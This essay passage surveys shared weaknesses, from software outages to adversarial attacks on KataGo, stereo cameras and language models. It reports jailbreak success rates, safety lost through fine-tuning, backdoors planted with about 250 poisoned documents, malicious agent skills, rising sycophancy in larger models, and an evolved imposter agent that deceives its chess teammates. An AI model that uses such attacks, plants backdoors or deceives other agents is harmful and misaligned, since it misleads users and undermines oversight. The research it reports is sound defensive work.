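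In several recent software failures, as in the corn blight, many users shared one weakness, but no outsider exploited it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. According to the company's root cause analysis, the update made its software look for 21 inputs when another part of the program supplied only 20. The software ran in the most privileged part of the operating system, so when it tried to read the missing input, the whole computer crashed. Earlier updates had not used the last input, so the mistake had gone unnoticed.

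CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Someone had to restart and repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike had sent the update to its customers without first trying it on a small share of them, and later introduced staged releases.

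The update was part of an adaptive defence. CrowdStrike sends out such files quickly so that its customers' computers can recognise new kinds of attack, and that speed let one mistake reach millions of machines before anybody could stop it. The main causes were that customers ran the same software and that their machines were tightly coupled. A staged release would have weakened the coupling without requiring customers to use different software, but it would also have delayed protection against new attacks.

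Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. The company reported that a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in a file used to recognise automated visitors. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that read it, causing the software to crash. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it across its network to respond to changing threats. At first, only some versions had the duplicates, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers initially suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing normally after about three hours.

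The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing services to other companies, involved the way parts of the system depended on each other. In its report, Amazon traced the outage to a program that maintains the internet addresses of a database service in Virginia. Amazon ran several copies of the program so that the work could continue if one failed. One copy fell behind and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database service with no addresses.

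Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but other Amazon services that relied on the database took much longer to recover. The system for starting new virtual servers, for example, had so much unfinished work that it could not catch up until engineers limited new requests. The cause was tight coupling, and the spare copies Amazon kept to protect against one kind of failure also made another kind possible.

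### The argument over software monoculture

Long before these outages, Daniel Geer and six colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance had created a software monoculture in which one flaw could expose most of the world's computers. They worried mainly about attackers, who could write one malicious program and use it almost everywhere.

Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, replied that computers differ far more than the comparison with crops implies. Two machines with the same operating system may have different settings, security software and network protection. In 2010 Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, largely accepted this point. He added that variety is expensive, and that a company may be safer with one system its staff understand well than with two they manage badly.

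Schneier also pointed out that a varied network can give an attacker more ways in. Suppose each operating system has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year, independently of the others. A company with one system has a 10% chance of having all its computers exposed. If it divides them between two systems, that chance falls to 1%, but the chance that at least some are exposed rises to 19%. Variety therefore helps against an attacker who wants to disable the whole company, but it hurts if the attacker needs only one computer to steal the company's secrets.

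The outages support part of Geer and colleagues' warning. CrowdStrike's faulty update did not affect computers running Apple's operating system or Linux, so companies that used a mixture could keep some machines working. But CrowdStrike's share of Windows computers was small, which suggests that a product can be dangerous without dominating the market if many important organisations use it and receive the same change at the same time.

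### Accidents that no one can rule out

Outages like Amazon's fit the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody expects or can quickly understand. Tightly coupled systems, unlike loosely coupled ones, don't give people time to work out what has happened and limit the damage.

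Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but an indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency supply of water. Each fault was manageable by itself, but the combination misled the operators.

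Perrow argues that organisations cannot easily solve this problem because complexity and tight coupling need opposite kinds of management. When faults combine unexpectedly, people on the spot must use their judgment, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow central instructions quickly. Safety devices can also add complexity, as Amazon's spare copies did.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin disagreed with Perrow after studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. On US aircraft carriers, they found that crews trained constantly, used overlapping checks and let junior members stop a landing if they saw a problem. Crews followed the normal chain of command in routine work, but when the pace increased, whoever had the most relevant knowledge made the decisions. This suggests that an organisation can switch between the two kinds of management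 that Perrow thought incompatible.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many dangerous incidents, some of which the organisations had failed to learn from, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. But none led to an accidental nuclear war, so a supporter of the high-reliability view could count the same record as a success. The disagreement is hard to settle because Perrow does not predict how often accidents will happen, and a safe record may mean only that an accident has not happened yet.

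### Failures and quiet successes

Both schools chose cases partly by their outcomes. Perrow began with accidents, and his critics began with organisations that had avoided them. To find out how often complex, tightly coupled systems fail, researchers would need to choose systems before knowing whether they fail, and then count how many do.

A pattern in recorded disasters can mislead unless we know how common each kind of system is. Suppose that 90 out of 100 recorded disasters happened in uniform systems. If 90% of all systems are uniform, uniform systems failed no more often than the others. Successes are also easy to overlook. American farmers grew corn with Texas cytoplasm for years before it failed in 1970, and seed companies saved money on each harvest, but people mostly remember the failure.

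These cases also provide little evidence about how well adversaries can find weaknesses. The only adversaries were the predatory traders, and the evidence about their intentions is the least certain. The blight fungus evolved without planning, and the software companies caused their own outages. A capable attacker might have chosen a worse moment or kept the failure going after engineers began repairs, but would first have had to discover the flaw and gain a way to trigger it.

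## Attack experiments on superhuman Go programs

Researchers have directly measured how hard it is to find a weakness in programs that play the board game Go. The failures in crops, banks and software are weak evidence of this difficulty, because hardly anyone was looking for a weakness. In the Go experiments, researchers built an adversary, recorded how much computing it needed to beat a program far stronger than any human, and then tested whether the program's defences could withstand further attacks.

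### How KataGo learns and plays

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along a line form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when these experiments began, combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. The search follows those moves several turns ahead, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and picks the move with the best prospects. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

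KataGo's network learns from games the program plays against itself (self-play). Training adjusts the network to predict which moves the search will choose and who will win. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

Researchers had good reasons to expect self-play to remove weaknesses, since each player improves by punishing the other's mistakes. An idealised version provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, at which no opponent can exploit the program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) add that Go has a small attack surface, because an opponent can influence the program only through legal moves, and that they see no fundamental conflict in Go between playing well on average and in the worst case.

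### An attacker that plays badly and wins

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this expectation by training an adversary to beat one version of KataGo. The adversary practised against frozen copies, which did not learn from their losses. The researchers could see the network's output for any position, but not its internal parameters. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

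The adversary started against an early, weaker version of KataGo because it would have learned very little from losing every game to a full-strength one. As it began to win, it moved on to stronger versions with more search.

The adversary first learned to exploit how a game ends. Play stops when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the strict scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

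The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, known as a cyclic group, around a few of the adversary's stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside first, as an amateur would. But for most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

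The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program with 4,096 visits. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, or 10% by Tseng and colleagues' later estimate. That much computation would take six years on a single V100, a processor widely used in AI research. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

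The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. This shows that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, since a player that was simply better at Go would beat the amateurs too.

These results are the clearest evidence from a machine for the first two claims about specialised systems. KataGo plays far better than people in the positions it usually encounters but worse than an amateur in some rare ones, which an adversary can create in almost every game. However, the experiment doesn't show that KataGo's narrow focus on Go causes this weakness, because it didn't include a broader program of similar strength. Language models, which are much broader, also fail under attack.

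### People can learn the trick

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, a collection of game records from the project, he beat a leading KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games under normal conditions on a public server. He also won six of nine games against Leela Zero, another strong program, when it used 4,096 visits.

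He even beat the KataGo-based program after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent.

Other people have used the trick against at least four more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. A person who understands why the ring is vulnerable can adjust to a different opponent, but the computer adversary did less well against other programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because it was still predicting KataGo's replies.

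Go programs built by separate teams thus shared a weakness, much as corn hybrids from many inbred lines shared one cytoplasm. An attacker could find the weakness in a publicly available program and then use it against a private one.

### Training KataGo on the attack

KataGo's developer responded by adding the attack to the program's training. From December 2022, 0.08% of self-play games started from positions in which the attack was already under way, and this share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell to zero after this training.

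Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended program. They report in their introduction that this raised its win rate from 0% to 92% with 8% as much computing as the defence, but they don't specify there how much KataGo was searching. Their detailed results include lower win rates at high amounts of search. Against the May 2024 version, their best adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It used the same basic trick with a larger, more elongated ring.

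A separate adversary found a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but the rules forbid that reply because it would repeat an earlier position. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits, and training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so it included the information needed to avoid the mistake. We cannot tell whether the new training created this weakness or it already existed.

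### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Since KataGo could learn to resist a known attack, Tseng and colleagues tried to find and block many attacks in turn. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play.

By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, and it could still beat the early ones. But the adversary from the final round, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

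Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary that had played none of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. *Iterated adversarial training*, a set of annotated games, shows how this adversary builds its trap. It first encourages KataGo to make bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. These are usually efficient because they are hard to cut apart. In one game, KataGo made joints on moves 24, 28 and 52, and by move 102 they had become part of a large ring. The attack thus exploits moves that work well for KataGo in normal games.

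The nine rounds also weakened KataGo's ordinary play somewhat. The version from before the experiment beat the defended version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues had accepted this risk by using many more adversarial games than KataGo's developer did.

Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. This favours the attacker, who needs only one attack that works, while a defender who wants to block every attack has to use that much computing to find each one.

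### A different kind of network

KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might come from its use of a convolutional neural network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and the test might fail for a ring that stretches across the board.

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. The program reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, once retrained, beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even without retraining, the adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

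The adversary had received more than four times as much training in total as this victim, although most of it was earlier training against KataGo. The victim was also much weaker than KataGo. The result shows that convolution is not necessary for the weakness, but a much larger transformer might still do better.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success by combining convolutional and transformer designs. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 24% for their mixed network, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional one. But those games came from an adversary trained to beat KataGo, not the mixed network. KataGo's first defence also worked against existing attacks and failed only when an adversary trained against it.

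### What extra search buys

If the network misjudges a position, searching further ahead might correct the error. The attackers below all used only 600 visits per move, while the amount of search KataGo used varied.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Attacker's win rate with less search by KataGo | Attacker's win rate with more search by KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | Original | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
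| December 2023 | Retrained | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Retrained | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | From the final round | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | New | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

More search helped in every case, but by very different amounts. The undefended program still lost most of its games after a roughly 2,400-fold increase in search, enough that a single move would take over an hour on a powerful home computer. The search has the same weakness as the network because it uses the network to select moves to explore and evaluate the results. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search may spend little time on the moves that capture it.

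Search was much more effective against the new adversary after the nine rounds of training. Eight times as much search nearly eliminated that attack, and the adversary stopped improving with further training. The 81% figure therefore shows that an attack trained with relatively little compute can beat the defended program when it plays quickly. The adversary from the final round is better evidence that the weakness persists when KataGo has more time, but it took about five times as much compute to train.

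### Why the weakness persists

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. In training, KataGo mostly plays an opponent with the same strengths and mistakes. If neither player recognises that a ring is in danger, neither will try to capture it, and their games will contain few examples for the network to learn from. Many Go programs train this way, which would explain why they share the weakness. However, Tseng and colleagues reached this view mainly by ruling out convolution, and acknowledge that deep learning more generally could be at fault.

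Ju and colleagues' results suggest that self-play does not fully explain the weakness. Their convolutional network learned from a million games between strong human players, yet the attack still had an estimated 70% chance of working against it. The rings used in the attack are probably also rare in games between good human players, so the lack of examples may matter more than whether people or programs played the training games. This evidence comes from only one fairly small network tested on 24 games.

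KataGo kept losing after its defenders gave it more examples, so a lack of examples cannot fully explain its losses. The adversaries in all nine rounds used rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. These differences barely matter to a person, who can learn to capture the inner stones first and apply that to a ring of any size. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

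More varied training might help, since each adversary in the nine rounds was a modified version of the one before. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, developing faster ways to find many different attacks or training against a population of players with different strategies.

Some evidence from simpler games supports training against varied opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a training method for laser tag and car racing that keeps a population of opponents and repeatedly selects the combinations of opponent and surroundings in which the learner has most room to improve. The method made agents more robust, but they were compared mainly in matches against other trained agents, which is an easier test than facing an adversary trained to beat one particular agent.

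Researchers have also built strong programs for poker and the board game Stratego with methods that aim more directly at a Nash equilibrium. The poker program beat professional players, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out an exploitable weakness, since KataGo was also strong against people and had one.

### The advantage of a frozen opponent

The main objection to these experiments is that the adversary could practise without limit against a victim that never changed. A company could limit how many games a stranger plays against its program, or watch for players who keep trying variations on one attack. A program that learned during play might also learn to counter an attack after losing to it a few times. Tseng and colleagues propose testing defences that keep updating while an adversary is learning. But all of their victims were fixed during the attacks, so their results show the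 limits of occasional retraining, not of adaptation in general.

The assumption of a fixed opponent is realistic, because anyone can download KataGo and practise against it, and many companies release AI models that do not learn while people use them. Wang and colleagues also point out that once an adversary has found a weakness in one program, a human can use it to beat a similar program without access to that program's network output.

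Replacing a program regularly may offer limited protection because attackers can reuse earlier work. Tseng and colleagues list 3,671 days of V100 computing for the adversary that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo, but only about 290 of those days were new training. The rest had gone into the older adversary it started from. The new training took less than 1% of the total computing used to produce that version of KataGo, so updating the program gained its defenders relatively little.

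### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve since these tests. According to KataGo's project news, volunteers were still contributing to its training in May 2025, and the project released new transformer-based networks in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That may help against cyclic attacks, but the announcement is about ordinary analysis. The latest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so it is unclear how vulnerable the newer networks are.

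In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin had studied KataGo for months and thought its weakness was that it plays too perfectly and doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind.

Shin's match against KataGo is more informative about the program's strength than about exploitation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts the head start at roughly 18 points and describes conventional play in the second game. Shin followed a standard opening for more than 50 moves and later split one of KataGo's large groups in two. He won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so he might have lost both without the extra stones. Shin said he could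 not be confident of winning consistently even with two stones.

Shin, the best player in the world, received a two-stone handicap and won narrowly. Pelrine gave KataGo nine stones and still won, because he knew a trick. They played different versions of the program under different conditions, but the contrast suggests that knowing a program's weakness can help far more than general skill.

### Stripes that mislead depth perception

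A machine can have an easily exploited weakness even if it was never trained by self-play. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes one in stereo cameras, which vehicles, drones and robots use to judge distance. An object appears in slightly different positions in the images from two side-by-side cameras, and the shift is larger for closer objects. To measure the shift, the system has to match each point in one image with the same point in the other.

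Repeated patterns make this difficult because one stripe looks much like the next. Suppose an object 10 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between the images, and its stripes are 5 pixels apart. A system that matches a stripe with its neighbour could measure a shift of 25 pixels and place the object at 8 metres, or measure 15 pixels and place it at about 13 metres.

Sara Rampazzi's team at the University of Florida, working with two Japanese universities, found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's vision system judged part of it to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place can cause this error, and so can an ordinary striped fence, without an attacker.

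The Go programs shared a weakness despite having different networks, but their training was similar. The stereo systems also share a weakness, although they calculate depth by different methods, some of which involve no AI. Switching from one stereo system to another might provide little protection, since both could have trouble with repeated patterns.

Rampazzi's team tried to fix the cause directly rather than just train AI models on more examples of misleading patterns. For conventional algorithms, they wrote software that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the system from choosing a wrong match. They also changed how the AI models respond to such patterns, and tested the defences in simulations and on a real vehicle. KataGo's failure to learn a general rule from many examples is a good reason to try this approach. However, KataGo's defences also worked against the attacks they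 were designed for, so a harder test would be to have an attacker who knows about the new defences search for a pattern that still works.

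## Tests of larger, more general and adaptive AI models

The Go programs and stereo systems each do one job, so their failures don't show whether a larger or broader AI model would be harder to exploit. Researchers have studied this mainly in language models, which learn to predict text by training on huge amounts of it and can then answer questions, translate or write programs. Developers usually train these models further to refuse harmful requests. An attack on this training succeeds if it gets the model to comply with such a request.

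### The cost of defending larger models

One way to defend a model is adversarial training, in which developers attack it themselves and train it on the results. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated how the cost of defending a model grows with its size, using the rule

B = aN^α

Here N is the number of parameters, B is the effort needed to reduce failures to a fixed level, and a and α are constants estimated from data. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model, so it takes up a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to the model. If α is above 1, that share grows.

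Howe and colleagues trained eight open language models from the Pythia family, with between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters, to sort text into categories such as spam and ordinary messages. They then attacked each model over several rounds and trained it on the attacks. Canale used their data to work out how much computation this took before at most 10% of attacks succeeded. Canale registered the method of analysis before looking at the outcomes, which prevents a researcher from picking the method that gives the most striking result.

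On the spam task, α was about 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger therefore took about four times as much computing to defend, but as a share of the computing used for original training, this was about 40% of what the smaller model needed. The larger model also needed about 60% fewer training examples.

This result may make the large models look better than they are. The smallest model went through 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, which Canale says plausibly inflated the small models' costs. The test attack also used the same amount of search at every model size, whereas a real attacker can spend more on a more valuable target. According to Canale's review of earlier work, Howe and colleagues found that scaling up attacks outpaced adversarial training.

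Larger size also did not help the models generalise from one kind of attack to another. When Howe and colleagues trained the models against a weaker attack, the stronger attack still succeeded at least 15% of the time against models of every size, above the 10% target.

Canale also ran experiments on Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Correcting false answers took roughly the same amount of computing at every size (α = −0.05). Correcting a stated preference for things like power, wealth or survival took more computing in larger models, but the increase was less than proportional to size (α = 0.48). But among the largest models, the computing needed rose almost in proportion to size, so the slower growth may not continue in bigger ones.

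Before any correction, false answers fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest, but the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated opinion rose from 61% to 96%.

### The cost of attacking larger models

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead counted the calculations that each attack required. They attacked versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, allowing up to ten attempts for each harmful request. The table compares the smallest and largest versions.

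| Type of attack | Rise in computing needed for 50% success | Success against the smallest model | Success against the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 20 times | 99% | 73% |
| Moderate | 2.5 times | 99% | 97% |
| Cheap | 2.8 times | 99% | 94% |

The 20-fold rise in computation is weaker protection than it appears, because most of it comes from running a bigger model rather than from needing more attempts. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the more compute-intensive attack has to run the model many times in each attempt. An attacker can also avoid the extra computation by choosing the less intensive attack, which still works 94% of the time.

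Attackers can also save money by preparing the expensive attack on a small model and then using it on a larger one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this against a model with 8 billion parameters, 15% of the attacks succeeded, and further computing did little to raise that rate. Transferred attacks are far less effective than direct ones, but they don't require access to the larger model's parameters.

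All three models in the size comparison are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Evidence from other models is mixed. Canale's review cites one study in which models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Another study found no relationship between size and robustness within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

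In some tests, larger models did worse. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) tested LLaMA-2, an older family of open models from Meta, on texts that an attacker had altered without changing their meaning much. In five of six comparisons, the 13-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy than the 7-billion-parameter one.

They also compressed the larger model to about half its size. Compression generally made it more robust to altered texts, but much more likely to reveal personal details from earlier in a conversation. The compressed versions revealed these details in response to 26% to 57% of direct requests, depending on the compression method, compared with 6% before compression.

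### Narrow training and lost safeguards

Companies often adapt a general model to one field by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on examples from that field. Asante and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on mathematics. Before and after fine-tuning, they asked it whether the actions in short scenarios were wrong, using prompts designed to suppress its ethical judgment. The share of immoral actions it called "not wrong" rose from 10.2% to 91.8%.

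The narrow training had little safety training to remove, because this was the base version of LLaMA-2, which had not had the safety training that Meta gave the chat version. The model may instead have become more obedient. Asante and colleagues found that the chat versions were also easier to manipulate in this way than the base versions, and they attribute this to the training that taught the chat versions to follow instructions. Practice with mathematics problems may have taught the base model a similar habit. If so, it became easier to exploit because it gained a general skill, not because it became narrower.

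The figure is also hard to interpret because the test counts only immoral scenarios. A model that answered "not wrong" to everything would score 100%, even if the prompts had no influence on it. Fine-tuning had more mixed effects on altered texts. Training on mathematics or programming increased the loss of accuracy in 17 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in the other 7.

*Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) reports a better test of whether narrowness makes a model easier to exploit. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 that did have safety training, fine-tuned separate copies on different data, and tried three kinds of attack on each.

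| Fine-tuning data | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 18.8% |
| General and harmless | 20.4% |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% |
| Law | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
| Harmful requests with answers (two datasets) | 42.5% and 61.7% |

Training on narrow but harmless data made very little difference. The success rates for each attack are consistent with a test of 80 requests. If so, the engineering data led to about one more success per attack, and the law and cybersecurity data to about two. General data had a similar effect, so the content of the examples mattered far more than how narrow they were. The comparison is imperfect because the general dataset had 52,002 examples and the narrow ones had roughly 500 to 1,100, although Pandey and colleagues stopped training each model at the same level of error.

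Safety training can also wear off when later training is broad. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The low-effort attack always worked on the original model, but only 50% of the time after the model had learned from examples of good answers. Its success rate rose to 67% after training on preferences between answers, and to 90% after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. None of these stages specialised the model in a single field, so the erosion of earlier training explains the rise better than specialisation does.

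### Training against more kinds of attack

Safety training can be too specialised. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, with a version that had received extra safety training. With the extra training, the moderate attack's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, and that of the attack needing the fewest resources hardly changed. But the success rate of the attack needing the most resources rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the extra training did not cover attacks of this kind. This is one pair of models, but the extra training clearly failed the condition that closing one gap should not open another.

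Training on a wider range of attacks may avoid this. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score texts, such as those that rank passages for a search engine. A successful attack on these models is easy to define. An attack on a search model succeeds if, for example, an irrelevant passage is ranked first, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

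Tamber and colleagues found that training against a single kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Training against a combination of kinds could give stronger protection, even against an attack that one of the single-attack methods was aimed at. This combined training could also improve the models' ordinary performance, which fits Kitano's argument that robustness and performance trade off only in a system close to its optimum. The result also supports the suggestion to train KataGo against more varied opponents, though this is untested in Go. Tamber and colleagues warn that models can look more robust than they are if the attacker has too little time to search, so they allowed up to 512 steps for attacks that alter a text gradually.

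### Reasoning for longer

A model can also respond to an attack without retraining, by reasoning for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) tested this on two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, without training them against the attacks. Longer reasoning reduced the success rate of most attacks, in many cases towards zero. Unlike adversarial training, this method does not require developers to have seen the attack before.

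Extra reasoning helped less, however, when it was unclear what the rules allowed, presumably because reasoning cannot settle what the rules leave undefined. Longer reasoning could also fail, as KataGo's search did, if every step depended on the same mistaken judgment. It also makes the defender use more computation on every request, including harmless ones, unless the model can identify which requests need it.

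### Poisoned data and memory

An adversary can also influence a system through the outside data it learns from. In data poisoning, the adversary plants examples in that data, often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger models' extra training data did not protect them from a few poisoned documents. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. The main backdoor they tested only made the model produce gibberish, and more complicated behaviour may be harder to plant. Canale's review also cites a study of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in which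 the larger ones were more susceptible to poisoning.

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, explain why poisoned examples are harder to filter out of a large model's training data. The leading defences look for examples with an unusual effect on the model, where the effect is a list of numbers, one for each parameter. Suppose that, for harmless examples, each number varies randomly around zero by about 1. The typical distance of a harmless example from the average is then the square root of the number of parameters, which is 2 for a model with 4 parameters and 100 for a model with 10,000.

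A filter that accepts typical distances therefore also accepts a poisoned example that is 100 units off in a single direction. If 1% of the examples are like this, they move the average by 1 unit in the adversary's chosen direction, compared with 0.02 units in the small model. A better filter could look for groups of examples that are off in the same direction, so the argument applies mainly to simple filters.

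Removing a backdoor is difficult unless the defender knows the trigger. Canale planted a backdoor in each of five versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed it from every model when the trigger was known, but four of the five models still had it after 4,096 examples when the trigger was unknown. The experiment's design may have made removal harder than usual, because the new training could not change the part of the model that held the backdoor and could only counteract its effects.

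Memory gives attackers a similar opening without any retraining. Many AI systems look up documents, and Tamber and colleagues note that an adversary who can add passages to the collection may get the system to retrieve them. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, face the same danger when they pick up skills from others. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) cites a report that ClawHub, a collection of add-on skills for agents, contained a substantial number of malicious ones. A system that stops learning and looks nothing up avoids these attacks, but it keeps any weaknesses it already has.

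### An imposter among cooperating agents

Agents that work in groups also learn from one another, so a dishonest member can influence the rest. Le Mercier and colleagues measured the damage with teams of four agents playing chess against a program of roughly master strength. On each turn, a chess engine offered four moves of different quality, which the agents analysed, discussed and voted on. An imposter tried to talk the others into a weak move. The researchers used an evolutionary search to develop 240 imposter strategies that did damage and evaded detection.

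They played 20 games under each set of conditions and scored the final positions in hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means the team was about a pawn ahead.

| Team | Median final score |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0 |
| Four honest agents | +198 |
| One member honest but weak at chess | +91 |
| Four honest agents, warned of a possible imposter | +46.5 |
| One imposter with an early strategy | −116 |
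| One imposter with a highly evolved strategy | −284.5 |
| Evolved imposter, agents warned | +145 |
| Evolved imposter, detector reports its suspicions to the agents | +30.5 |
| Evolved imposter, detector expels suspects | +262 |

A single evolved imposter turned a clear advantage into a clear disadvantage, whereas an incompetent but honest member did much less harm.

Warning the agents about a possible imposter raised the score by about 430 points in a game with an evolved imposter, but lowered it by about 152 in a game without one. If these medians approximate the averages, the warning is worthwhile only if more than about a quarter of games include such an imposter. The warned agents treated a possible imposter as a certain one, and accused honest teammates and sometimes themselves. They also produced 57% more reasoning, but this did not stop them from making that mistake.

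Le Mercier and colleagues got better results from a detector that did not take part in the discussion, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. It flagged the evolved imposter in only 34% of turns, but one correct detection was enough if it could expel an agent for the rest of the game. It removed the imposter in 89% of games and expelled only one honest agent in all 20.

Telling the agents about the detector's suspicions worked less well, partly because they misread the reports. In games without an imposter, honest agents who argued for the best move against the majority gave in 31% of the time without a report, and 85% of the time after a report that cleared their teammates. Several had taken the report as a sign that their teammates were good at chess.

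Expulsion succeeded partly because the same agent was the imposter throughout those games. In the others, the role passed to a random agent each turn, which would have made expulsion much less useful. Le Mercier and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply beyond chess. All four agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the experiment does not show whether a more varied group would have resisted the imposter better.

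### The case for specialised AI

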